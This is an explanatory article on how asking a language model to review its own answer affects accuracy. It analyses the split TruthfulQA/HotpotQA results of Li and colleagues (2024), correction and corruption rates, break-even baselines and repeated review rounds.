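# When self-reflection hurts: how asking a language model to review its own answer helps some tasks and harms others

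## What a reflection prompt does and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A reflection prompt tells the model to review an answer it has given and answer again, which is a simple way to try to correct wrong answers. The prompt can be as short as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used on school mathematics problems.

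*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) found that reflection raised a ChatGPT model's scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and lowered them on HotpotQA, which mostly requires combining facts from two passages. Understanding this difference requires knowing exactly what text the model receives when it reviews its own answer and what researchers count as help or harm.

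### Sampling

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, which in theory makes the answer repeatable. In practice, the services most people use to access these models can return different text even at zero, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

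A changed answer after a review is weak evidence that the review did anything, because a model's answers can vary from sample to sample. Suppose a model gets a question right in three samples out of four. If it answers twice independently, with no review in between, one answer will be right and the other wrong 37.5% of the time.

### The three calls

A call is one request to the model, which receives text and returns text. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the text of each call must include everything the model should take into account. The usual reflection step takes three calls.

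| Call | Text that goes in | Text that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, any passages, the question | Initial answer |
| 2 | The same, plus the initial answer and a request to review it | Critique |
| 3 | The same, plus the critique and a request to answer again | Revision |

One HotpotQA question, which Li and colleagues also use as an example, is "What nationality was James Henry Miller's wife?" Answering it requires two of the supplied passages. One is about Ewan MacColl, an English folk singer whose real name was James Henry Miller. The other is about Peggy Seeger, an American folksinger who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to MacColl until his death in 1989. The reader has to connect Miller to MacColl and MacColl to Seeger to reach the answer, "American".

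For HotpotQA, Li and colleagues word the request in call 2 as "Please review and critique your previous response". They also warn against unnecessary apologies and remind the model that it can refer back to the passages. Call 3 contains no facts about Miller or Seeger that were missing from call 1, only added instructions and the model's own writing. If the revision is better, the model has made better use of what it already had. The critique also becomes part of the input to the revision, even if it is poor.

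Two invented reviews illustrate this. In both, the model first answers "American". In the first review, it retraces the steps (Miller performed as MacColl, Seeger was MacColl's wife, and the passage describes Seeger as American) and keeps its answer. In the second, it objects that Miller was an English singer and that his wife had lived in Britain for more than 30 years, so it changes the answer to "British". The facts in the second critique all come from the passages, but the inference is bad, and no step in the procedure checks inferences.

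Some researchers skip the critique and have the model revise its answer directly, which the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls direct refinement. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-call form for logic puzzles and word games but keeps the separate critique for harder reasoning questions. In some runs in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), the second call asks only for a verdict, KEEP or CHANGE.

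Li and colleagues instead make the step bigger. They sample four initial answers independently, get a critique of each, and put all four answer–critique pairs into the final call, for a total of nine generated texts per question. A final answer that draws on four attempts might beat a single attempt even if the critiques were worthless, so they also run an exploration-only baseline, in which the final call contains the sampled answers but no critiques. The difference between the two conditions is a fair measure of what the critiques add.

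Extra samples can improve accuracy substantially without any reflection. Huang and colleagues tested self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. With three samples, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%. A single answer is therefore a weak baseline for a reflection method that makes three calls.

### Where the feedback comes from

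Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for revision in which the model relies only on its own abilities, with no outside information about whether it was right. The Miller example is intrinsic because the model had the passages from the start. If call 2 also included the result of a web search on Peggy Seeger, or a person's remark that the answer is wrong, it would be revision with external feedback. In a programming task, the error message from running the code would be external feedback. Such feedback is often useful, but Stav and colleagues point out that gains obtained with it do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

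An oracle label is an unusual kind of external feedback because it is the correct answer itself. The experimenter compares "American" with the answer key, finds a match, and stops. Only wrong answers go on to review, so the model cannot change "American" to "British" and the score cannot fall. Kamoi and colleagues class such experiments as unrealistic because nobody asking a real question has the key. They also object to a less obvious arrangement, in which the model may use a search engine when revising but not when first answering. This may produce a good system, but it does not show that revising helped, since the search could have improved the first answer directly.

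A model can also repeat the review, critiquing each revision and then revising again. Each round adds two calls, so Huang and colleagues count one call for a plain answer, three for one round and five for two. Li and colleagues rule out repeated reviews in their main experiments, reasoning that asking again can hint to the model that its earlier answer was wrong.

### Early methods, 2022 and 2023

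Much of the early work rested on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied a version of this idea in *Constitutional AI*. They took a model that would give harmful answers, for instance on how to hack a neighbour's wifi, asked it to identify what was harmful in its response, and then asked it to rewrite the response to remove that content. They used the rewritten answers to train a safer model.

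Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, but scores for pure helpfulness fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and omitting them made no noticeable difference for large models. Factual accuracy was not the aim. The request also specified what kind of fault to look for, which a general request to check an answer about Miller's wife does not do.

In March 2023, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model answer, comment on its answer and rewrite it, up to four times. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but gains varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy on school mathematics rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT reviewed its own mathematics, its feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases.

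An unclear first prompt also explains some of the larger gains. One of the seven tasks was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and Self-Refine raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt had not clearly told the model to use all of them. When they added that instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts without review and 75.1% after it.

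*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023) reported the result closest to the present question. Its system writes a note to itself after a failed attempt and tries again with the note in its prompt. The paper reported a 20% improvement on 100 HotpotQA questions, and a score of 91% on the programming test HumanEval, where GPT-4 had scored 80%. On HotpotQA, however, the system relied on a grader with the correct answer to identify failed attempts. Huang and colleagues found that such gains vanished without this kind of oracle label.

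### Four outcomes

After a researcher grades the initial answer and the revision, each question falls into one of four groups. The table uses Zhang's names for these groups, and its example answers are again invented.

| Outcome | Name | Initial answer | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | Correct preserved | American | American |
| Right turns wrong | Harmful flip | American | British |
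| Wrong turns right | Helpful flip | English | American |
| Wrong stays wrong | Persistent error | English | British |

Reflection changes accuracy only when it turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that reflection makes right, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Because the two rates have different denominators, neither can be determined from the change in accuracy.

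A small change in accuracy can hide many changes to individual answers. Stav and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy only fell from 35.0% to 34.5% after the review step, but more than a quarter of the grades changed, with 12.75% of all questions going from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

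In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine, an early reflection method, on GPT-4o, a later model from 2024. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle where most first answers were wrong, the model corrected wrong answers on 27.55% of all items and spoiled right ones on 11.22%, so accuracy roughly doubled to 33.67%. On word sorting, where most first answers were right, it corrected 7.5% and spoiled 15%, so accuracy fell from 86.25% to 78.75%.

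The measured effect of reflection depends on how answers are graded. Exact match, a common automatic method for HotpotQA, accepts an answer only if its wording matches the reference answer. "The United States" would fail if the reference answer were "American". Li and colleagues found that exact match often gave zero to answers with the right meaning, so they graded 1,000 randomly chosen questions by hand instead. If a revision only made a correct answer wordier, exact match could count it as a change from right to wrong.

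### The two datasets

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a small, deliberately difficult set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. The largest GPT-3 model answered that smashing a mirror would bring you seven years of bad luck.

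A model can pick up these errors by learning human writing well. The authors selected 437 of the questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and discarding any it consistently got right, so the test leans towards questions on which at least one model's first answer was unreliable. In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human participant on 94%.

The model answers each question from memory, without a supporting passage. Each question has true and false reference answers for scoring. A response counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. Lin and colleagues therefore score informativeness separately. The best model of 2021 gave answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21% of the questions.

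*HotpotQA* is far larger, with 112,779 questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected them by showing paid workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for questions that needed both. Many questions depend on a bridge entity, which links the two paragraphs but isn't named in the question. For example, Ewan MacColl links James Henry Miller to Peggy Seeger. Other questions ask for a comparison, such as whether the bands Iron Maiden and AC/DC are from the same country. In the standard "distractor" version, the two relevant paragraphs are shuffled among eight irrelevant ones.

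Some of the questions are not truly multi-hop. Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 training questions because most of them could be answered from one paragraph. They drew the development set from the hard questions, but their manual check found that about 8% of it is not truly multi-hop either.

HotpotQA grades a question "easy" if it came from a worker who tended to write one-paragraph questions, "medium" if a 2018 question-answering model got it right with high confidence, and "hard" otherwise. Li and colleagues sort their results by these grades and describe them as human judgments. That overstates the human role, because the model's answers separate the medium questions from the hard ones.

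Two experiments that use HotpotQA may not test the same task. Li and colleagues included the passages in the prompt (open-book), so the model could reread them when reviewing its answer. Huang and colleagues ran a closed-book test on 100 questions, where the model could check its answer only against its memory.

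## The split result: gains on TruthfulQA, losses on HotpotQA

Li and colleagues released their study in April 2024 and published it that June with the NAACL conference on computational linguistics. Huang and colleagues had already found that reviewing hurt reasoning when the experimenter didn't use the answer key. Li and colleagues didn't use it either, and they also dropped repeated rounds of questioning. Under these stricter conditions, reflection still improved results on TruthfulQA and worsened them on HotpotQA.

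### The design

The main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613, a fixed version of the model behind ChatGPT, so an update from OpenAI could not change the results midway. The "16k" variant accepts longer inputs, which the final call needed because it contained several answers and their critiques.

The study compares the full reflection procedure (four independent answers, four critiques and a final answer) with standard prompting, which produces a single answer, and with the exploration-only baseline, which leaves out the critiques. The first comparison shows what a user would gain or lose by adopting the procedure, and the second isolates the effect of the critiques.

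The prompts for the two datasets are quite different. For TruthfulQA, the model receives only the question, and the request for a critique is just "Please critique your responses". For HotpotQA, it receives the passages, a worked example about the Earth being the third planet from the Sun, and an instruction to "Provide extremely concise answers with no explanation".

Because of that instruction, the first answer to the question about James Henry Miller's wife should be a word or two, such as "American", so it contains no reasoning to critique. Li and colleagues drop the demand for brevity in the critique call and restore it in the final one. Only the critique gives the model room to write out the steps from Miller to MacColl to Seeger. The loss on HotpotQA is more surprising because one might expect that extra room to help.

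The printed template for the final TruthfulQA call contains three earlier answers, but the main text gives four for both datasets. The template may be abbreviated.

### The main result

The study scores TruthfulQA answers with two automatic measures of how closely they resemble true and false reference answers. Rouge-1 counts shared words, and BLEURT is a trained model that estimates similarity of meaning. Such measures are usually reported as the percentage of questions on which the answer is closer to a true reference than to a false one. For HotpotQA, the main measure is accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, graded by hand, and the study also reports exact match.

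| Test and measure | Standard | Exploration-only | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, BLEURT | 66.8 ± 1.9 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Rouge-1 | 57.5 ± 1.1 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| HotpotQA, graded by hand | 80.3 ± 0.5 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 50.5 ± 0.4 | 47.3 | 37.0 |

On HotpotQA, reflection lowered hand-graded accuracy by 4.1 points compared with a single answer. Sampling four answers without critiques gave 80.8% accuracy, so the sampling alone did no harm. Adding the critiques lowered accuracy to 76.2%.

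On TruthfulQA, reflection beat a single answer by 6.0 points on BLEURT and 3.3 on Rouge-1. It beat the exploration-only baseline by 12.1 points on BLEURT, but half of that lead comes from the baseline scoring lower than a single answer, at 60.7 against 66.8. That drop is odd, because it barely shows up in Rouge-1. Also, when the same model wrote its answers in sequence, exploration alone scored 70.1, higher than a single answer. The 6.0-point gain is therefore a safer estimate of the benefit than the 12.1.

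### Could the differences be chance?

A different set of 1,000 questions would have given somewhat different scores. For a score near 80%, the typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues do not define the ±0.5 in the table, but it is too small to include this variation. It probably describes how much the score varied when the model answered the same questions again.

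If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.8 points. The HotpotQA loss of 4.1 points is 2.2 times that. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about half a point to a loss of nearly eight points, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

This calculation is rather pessimistic, because both conditions use the same questions. Stav and colleagues, who ran a similar comparison on newer models in 2026, use McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose grade changed. The HotpotQA loss is 41 questions in 1,000. That would be 3.2 standard errors if reflection had made 101 right answers wrong and corrected 60 wrong ones, but only 2.2 if it had made 191 wrong and corrected 150. Li and colleagues publish neither these counts nor any statistical test, although they call the TruthfulQA gain significant.

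TruthfulQA has 817 questions. If the scores are percentages of questions, and we again treat the two scores as independent, the BLEURT gain over a single answer is about 2.6 standard errors. The Rouge-1 gain is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

### Changes of wording

Reflection lowers HotpotQA accuracy by 13.5 points under exact match, but by only 4.1 points under hand grading. Most of the difference is probably due to changes in wording. If both measures cover the same questions and every exact match is also correct under hand grading, correct answers that fail exact match rise from 29.8% of all questions under standard prompting to 39.2% under reflection. Correct answers in the wrong form would then account for 9.4 of the 13.5 points.

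The wording of answers changes slightly even without critiques. In the exploration-only condition, exact match fell by 3.2 points while hand-graded accuracy rose by half a point. Anyone who repeats this experiment using only exact match will overstate the harm.

The same worry applies to TruthfulQA, where the study has no hand grading to check the automatic scores. A critique might make an answer longer and more guarded, and so closer to the wording of a true reference answer, without correcting any false belief. It might also make the model avoid committing to an answer, and Li and colleagues report no informativeness score that would show this. The model's answers may well have become more truthful, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the HotpotQA loss.

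The paper also does not state how many people graded the answers by hand, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which condition an answer came from. Short factual answers leave less room for judgment than essays, but a few dozen borderline cases could noticeably change a 41-question difference.

### LLaMA-2 and Mixtral

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on two models with downloadable weights, Meta's LLaMA-2-7b-chat and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1.

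| Model | Test and measure | Standard | Exploration-only | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | TruthfulQA, BLEURT | 60.9 ± 0.6 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | TruthfulQA, Rouge-1 | 53.8 ± 0.4 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | HotpotQA, graded by hand | 61.0 ± 1.0 | 62.9 | 57.5 |
| Mixtral | TruthfulQA, BLEURT | 71.5 ± 0.4 | 73.9 | 71.7 |
| Mixtral | TruthfulQA, Rouge-1 | 59.1 ± 1.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
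| Mixtral | HotpotQA, graded by hand | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 90.9 | 89.2 |

LLaMA-2's results are fairly similar to ChatGPT's. Its HotpotQA accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with a single answer and 5.4 points lower than with the exploration-only baseline. Its TruthfulQA gain was smaller, at 2.1 points on BLEURT, with no gain over a single answer on Rouge-1.

Mixtral's results only weakly support the "similar trend" that Li and colleagues describe. The HotpotQA loss against a single answer is 0.6 points, or six questions if they again graded 1,000, which is less than half a standard error. On TruthfulQA, reflection gains 0.2 BLEURT points over a single answer but scores 2.2 points below the exploration-only baseline. On Rouge-1, it scores 2.0 points above that baseline. Because the two measures disagree about whether the critiques help or hurt, neither is a good guide to their effect.

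Li and colleagues suggest that Mixtral responds weakly to instructions to reflect, so the critiques mostly distract it. They found that critiques barely changed how often it chose the majority answer among its samples. A simpler explanation may be that they used Mixtral's base model, since the name they give belongs to that model and not to the separate version Mistral released that was trained to follow instructions. If so, a request to critique would be expected to have little effect.

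The results are more consistent in direction than in size. On HotpotQA, reflection scored below both alternatives on all three models. On TruthfulQA, reflection never scored below a single answer on either measure, though one of the six comparisons was a tie and another was nearly a tie. Three models from 2023 are a small sample, and two of the three HotpotQA losses against a single answer are each small enough that they could be due to chance.

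### When the model answers in sequence

In the main experiment the four answers are independent. An appendix reports a variant in which each new answer is written with the earlier ones in the prompt. This is closer to what happens when a person asks a chatbot to try again. ChatGPT's HotpotQA results were much worse in this variant:

| HotpotQA, graded by hand | Standard | Exploration-only | Reflection |
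|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 80.3 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| Answers in sequence | 80.2 | 69.7 | 71.9 |

Asking the same question again after each answer, without a critique, lowered the score by 10.5 points. With critiques, it fell by 8.3 points. The repeated asking caused the loss here, and the critiques may have reduced it slightly, although the 2.2-point difference is only about one standard error on 1,000 questions.

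On HotpotQA without critiques, accuracy was 80.8% with independent answers and 69.7% with sequential answers. If both figures come from 1,000 questions, the gap is nearly six standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. For HotpotQA, this makes it hard to accept Li and colleagues' conclusion that there is "no significant difference" between the two procedures.

On TruthfulQA, the order mattered much less to the final result. Reflection scored 72.9 on BLEURT in the sequential version and 72.8 in the main experiment, and 59.0 and 60.8 respectively on Rouge-1. The critiques added 2.8 BLEURT points to the exploration-only score of 70.1 in the sequential version, compared with 12.1 points in the main experiment.

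The contrast also helps to interpret the main HotpotQA result. The final prompt with independently sampled answers also repeats the question after each one, so repeating the question is not harmful in itself. The difference is probably in the answers. Each independent answer is right about 80% of the time, so the final prompt usually contains mostly right answers. When the model answers in sequence, an unnecessary change from "American" to "British" stays in the prompt and can influence every later answer.

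### What the comparison can show

Li and colleagues take the HotpotQA result as a sign that reflection may harm multi-hop reasoning, but the experiment doesn't isolate multi-hop reasoning. The HotpotQA prompt includes the passages, so the model has to find the relevant facts in them and combine them, whereas it answers TruthfulQA from memory. The HotpotQA result therefore doesn't show what reflection does when a model has to recall two facts and combine them.

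TruthfulQA and HotpotQA also differ in required answer length, the wording of the critique prompt, and grading method, any of which could contribute to the split. A cleaner experiment would change one factor at a time. For example, the study could have asked one-step questions about the same passages, or run HotpotQA with and without the short-answer requirement, but it did neither.

ChatGPT's first answers were also right more often on HotpotQA, as far as such different scores can be compared, so there were more right answers that self-reflection could make wrong. Li and colleagues break down the HotpotQA results by question difficulty and by how reliably the model answered at first. They can only speculate that the TruthfulQA gain comes from weaker first answers and perhaps harder questions, because they could not measure either properly on that dataset.

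The paper acknowledges that its scope is narrow. Most of the work uses a single version of ChatGPT, results may differ between versions, and the study covers only two datasets.

### What has happened since

The study has reappeared once, as a chapter of Chenghao Yang's doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026). Yang is the study's second author, and a different person from the Yang who led the work on HotpotQA. The chapter has the same models, figures and conclusions, so it adds no new evidence.

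The dissertation's summaries are more negative about reflection than the chapter is. In the summaries, Yang writes that reflection often fails because models lack a deep grasp of what they have just written, and that it can reinforce their false statements. They leave out the TruthfulQA gain, even though TruthfulQA is the half of the study that deals most directly with false statements.

No one appears to have published a replication of the pair of tests on newer models. Stav and colleagues tested five recent models on six benchmarks, but not on TruthfulQA or HotpotQA. Two other studies include HotpotQA, but both differ from the 2024 experiment in important ways.

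The smaller of the two is in *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings. In one example, an agent tested two rounds of self-correction on 30 HotpotQA questions, without giving the models the passages. It scored the answers only by exact match. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, went from 13 right answers to 15 and then 16. GPT-3.5 went from 6 to 7 and back to 6. GPT-4o's gain is the opposite of the 2024 result, but it amounts to only three questions, and the model was answering from memory.

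*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful comparison. It tests several correction methods on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with about 100 questions per dataset. Without correction, GPT-3.5 scored 82.9% on HotpotQA, close to ChatGPT's 80.3% in the 2024 study, which suggests that the models had the passages in this study too. The table gives average HotpotQA scores across models for the four methods that use no outside tools.

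| Method | What the model does | Accuracy | Change from 80.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | Looks for problems in its answer, then improves it | 79.67 | −1.09 |
| CoVe | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 83.04 | +2.28 |
| Self-Refine | Gives itself feedback and rewrites | 85.49 | +4.73 |
| Reflexion without tools | Diagnoses a failed attempt and plans a new one | 69.52 | −11.24 |

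Of these methods, RCI is the closest to a plain reflection prompt. It asks for a critique with the same sentence that Huang and colleagues used, and it produced a small loss, in line with the 2024 result. But two of the other methods produced gains on the same dataset. The large loss came from Reflexion, whose prompt tells the model that its previous attempt was unsuccessful. Review evidently can help on HotpotQA, and whether it does can depend on how the review is set up.

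RCI's average loss of about one question in a hundred could easily be noise. Tie and colleagues give no error bars for their averages, and with 100 questions the standard error for a single model is about 4 points. Averaging over models reduces this error only partly, because a hard set of questions is likely to be hard for all of them.

Tie and colleagues report how often a review corrected wrong answers and how often it changed right answers to wrong ones, which the 2024 study does not. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet used CoVe on HotpotQA, it corrected 52.1% of its wrong answers and changed 6.7% of its right answers to wrong ones.

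## Corrections against corruptions: the arithmetic of a second pass

On HotpotQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 52.1% of its wrong answers on a second pass and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. Whether those rates raise the score depends on the baseline accuracy, because when most of the first answers are already right, a second pass can spoil more answers than it corrects.

### From two rates to one change

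Suppose a model answers N questions with baseline accuracy p, so that it gets pN right and (1 − p)N wrong. If reflection has a correction rate c and a corruption rate k, it turns c(1 − p)N wrong answers right and kpN right answers wrong. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives an identity:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × k

The table applies it to 1,000 questions, with a correction rate of 25% and a corruption rate of 10%.

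| Baseline | Wrong at first | Corrected | Right at first | Corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 125 | 500 | 50 | +7.5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 800 | 80 | −3.0 points |

The model reviews equally well in both rows. It loses accuracy at the 80% baseline because there are four right answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could correct.

Between the two baselines lies one at which gains and losses cancel. Setting the change to zero gives (1 − p)c = pk, and solving for p gives the break-even baseline:

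break-even baseline = c / (c + k)

In the example, the break-even accuracy is 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%. Reflection raises accuracy if the model's initial accuracy is below that level and lowers it if it is above. Based on Claude's correction and corruption rates on HotpotQA, its break-even accuracy there is about 89%.

The same condition can be written as a ratio. Reflection helps only if c / k is greater than p / (1 − p), the number of right first answers per wrong one. At ChatGPT's HotpotQA baseline of 80.3%, the correction rate must be more than about 4.1 times the corruption rate (0.803 / 0.197). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the required ratio rises steeply at high baselines, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%. Since a correction rate cannot exceed 100%, a model at 95% that corrupts more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects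 every error.

### One pair of rates, many names

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this identity in different terms. (Its lead author, Zhe Yang of Peking University, is not the Yang who worked on HotpotQA or the one who wrote the Chicago dissertation.) Its critique score is the correction rate. Its confidence level is the share of right answers that remain right after review, so the corruption rate is one minus the confidence level. Despite its name, the confidence level does not measure how sure the model says it is.

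Liu and Meng (*Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, 2026) and Reitich reached the break-even rule independently. Papers that coin other names for the two rates include *S²R* (2025), on training models to check their own work; *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compares model revision with human revision; and *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), on models that see other models' answers before revising.

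| Source | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Critique score | 1 − confidence level |
| Reitich | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
| Liu and Meng | Error correction rate | Error introduction rate |
| Zhang | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
| *S²R* | Incorrect to correct rate | Correct to incorrect rate |
| *Reflection or Re-Generation?* | Recovery rate | 1 − retention rate |
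| *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* | Beneficial revision rate | Harmful revision rate |

Some similar-looking figures include failed corrections. The "recall" in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), for example, is the share of wrong answers that the model flags for correction, and a flagged answer may still be wrong after the model revises it.

A share of all questions can also easily be mistaken for a correction or corruption rate. Wan and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, for example, are shares of all questions. Dividing corrections by the number of initially wrong answers, and corruptions by the number of initially right ones, gives rates of 33% and 65% for the Game of 24, and 55% and 17% for word sorting. Both rates were better for word sorting, but the model lost accuracy only on that task, because it had started at 86% there, compared with 17%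 on the Game of 24.

### Measured rates

Yang and colleagues measured the two rates for eleven models on six datasets. For the second pass, they asked the question again with the model's first answer in view, without requesting a critique. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with confidence levels converted to corruption rates and the break-even baseline added.

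| Model | Before | After | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 82.4 | 82.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 80.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 48.1 | 2.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 98.7 |

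GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 2.7 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.5 because only GPT-4 Turbo started above its break-even baseline. The two models' baselines are almost identical, so the results don't show that the older model was the better reviewer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates, GPT-4 Turbo would have lost slightly more, about 2.0 points.

The correction rates of strong models are estimated from few errors. Yang and colleagues sampled three answers per question from each commercial model, using 500 questions. GPT-4 Turbo initially gave about 1,404 right answers and 96 wrong ones. On review, it spoiled 45 of the right answers and corrected 23 of the wrong ones. Several of the 96 errors probably come from the same questions, so the model's break-even could easily be a few points higher or lower.

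Reflection can improve results even when a model's baseline is strong. Qwen2.5-72B started higher than GPT-4 Turbo and still gained, because it changed only about one right answer in a thousand to a wrong one. The gain was very small because the model also corrected few errors.

GPT-4 Turbo's rates also varied widely from one dataset to another:

| Dataset | Task | Before | After | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even |
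|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 79.1 | 81.9 | 26.2 | 3.3 | 88.8 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 82.5 | 83.9 | 27.9 | 4.2 | 86.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.6 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | 80.5 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 12.2 | 76.9 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 84.3 | 82.3 | 49.6 | 11.6 | 81.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice common sense | 85.0 | 77.4 | 52.9 | 18.3 | 74.3 |

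The model had both its highest correction rate and its largest loss of accuracy on CommonsenseQA. It corrected more than half of its errors but also changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 7.6 points. If only corrections were counted, this would have ranked as its best result.

Correction rates on tests with fixed options also include lucky guesses. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* notes that on four-option questions, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks another option at random will be right a third of the time. On a yes/no test like BoolQ, every switch away from a wrong answer is a correction. A 40% correction rate on BoolQ is therefore much less impressive than the same rate in mathematics.

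To compare models with different baselines, Yang and colleagues also propose a relative score, which places the accuracy after review between an assumed worst and best case. A score of 50 means no change. The worst case assumes that a model shown its own right answer will be right again at least as often as it is on a first attempt. GPT-4 Turbo violated that assumption on CommonsenseQA, where it answered 85.0% of questions correctly at first but kept only 81.7% of those right answers after review. Its score there was 20.2, the lowest in the study. The two rates and the baseline are easier to interpret and don't need this assumption.

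Zhang's results for open models show how strongly the baseline can matter. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both corrected 35.0% of their errors. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1, because their initial accuracies were 17.4% and 89.3%. The 17.4% is suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on GSM8K for the older Llama3-8B. Zhang's way of asking for the first answer may have lowered the score, in which case part of the gain comes from reversing that effect.

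For more recent models, Liu and Meng report that a corruption rate of about 0.5% cleanly separates models harmed by repeated self-correction from those that aren't. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. The identity doesn't imply one threshold for all models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained with a corruption rate of 4.4%. But a model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects a tenth of its errors breaks even at a corruption rate of 0.1 / 19, or about 0.5%. So the threshold is plausible for strong models on tests where they already make few errors, but too strict elsewhere.

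### Repeated rounds

If both rates stay the same from round to round, the identity also predicts what happens when the model reviews its answers repeatedly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work this out in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. After each round, the right answers are those that survived plus those the model has just corrected:

new accuracy = (1 − k) × old accuracy + c × (1 − old accuracy)

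Let U be the accuracy that a round leaves unchanged. Putting U on both sides and solving gives U = c / (c + k), which is the break-even baseline again. Now let a = 1 − c − k. Each round multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and U by a, so after t rounds

accuracy = U − a^t × (U − initial accuracy)

With rates of 25% and 10%, U is 71.4% and a is 0.65. Each round closes 35% of the remaining distance, whichever side the model starts on:

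| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5 | 62.4 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| 80% | 77.0 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 72.4 |

U is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for a model whose accuracy starts below it. If accuracy starts above U, repeated review lowers it towards U, which is then a lower bound. One of their experiments shows this. They artificially set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and repeated review brought all of them to the same final level, so the runs that started at 100% must have fallen.

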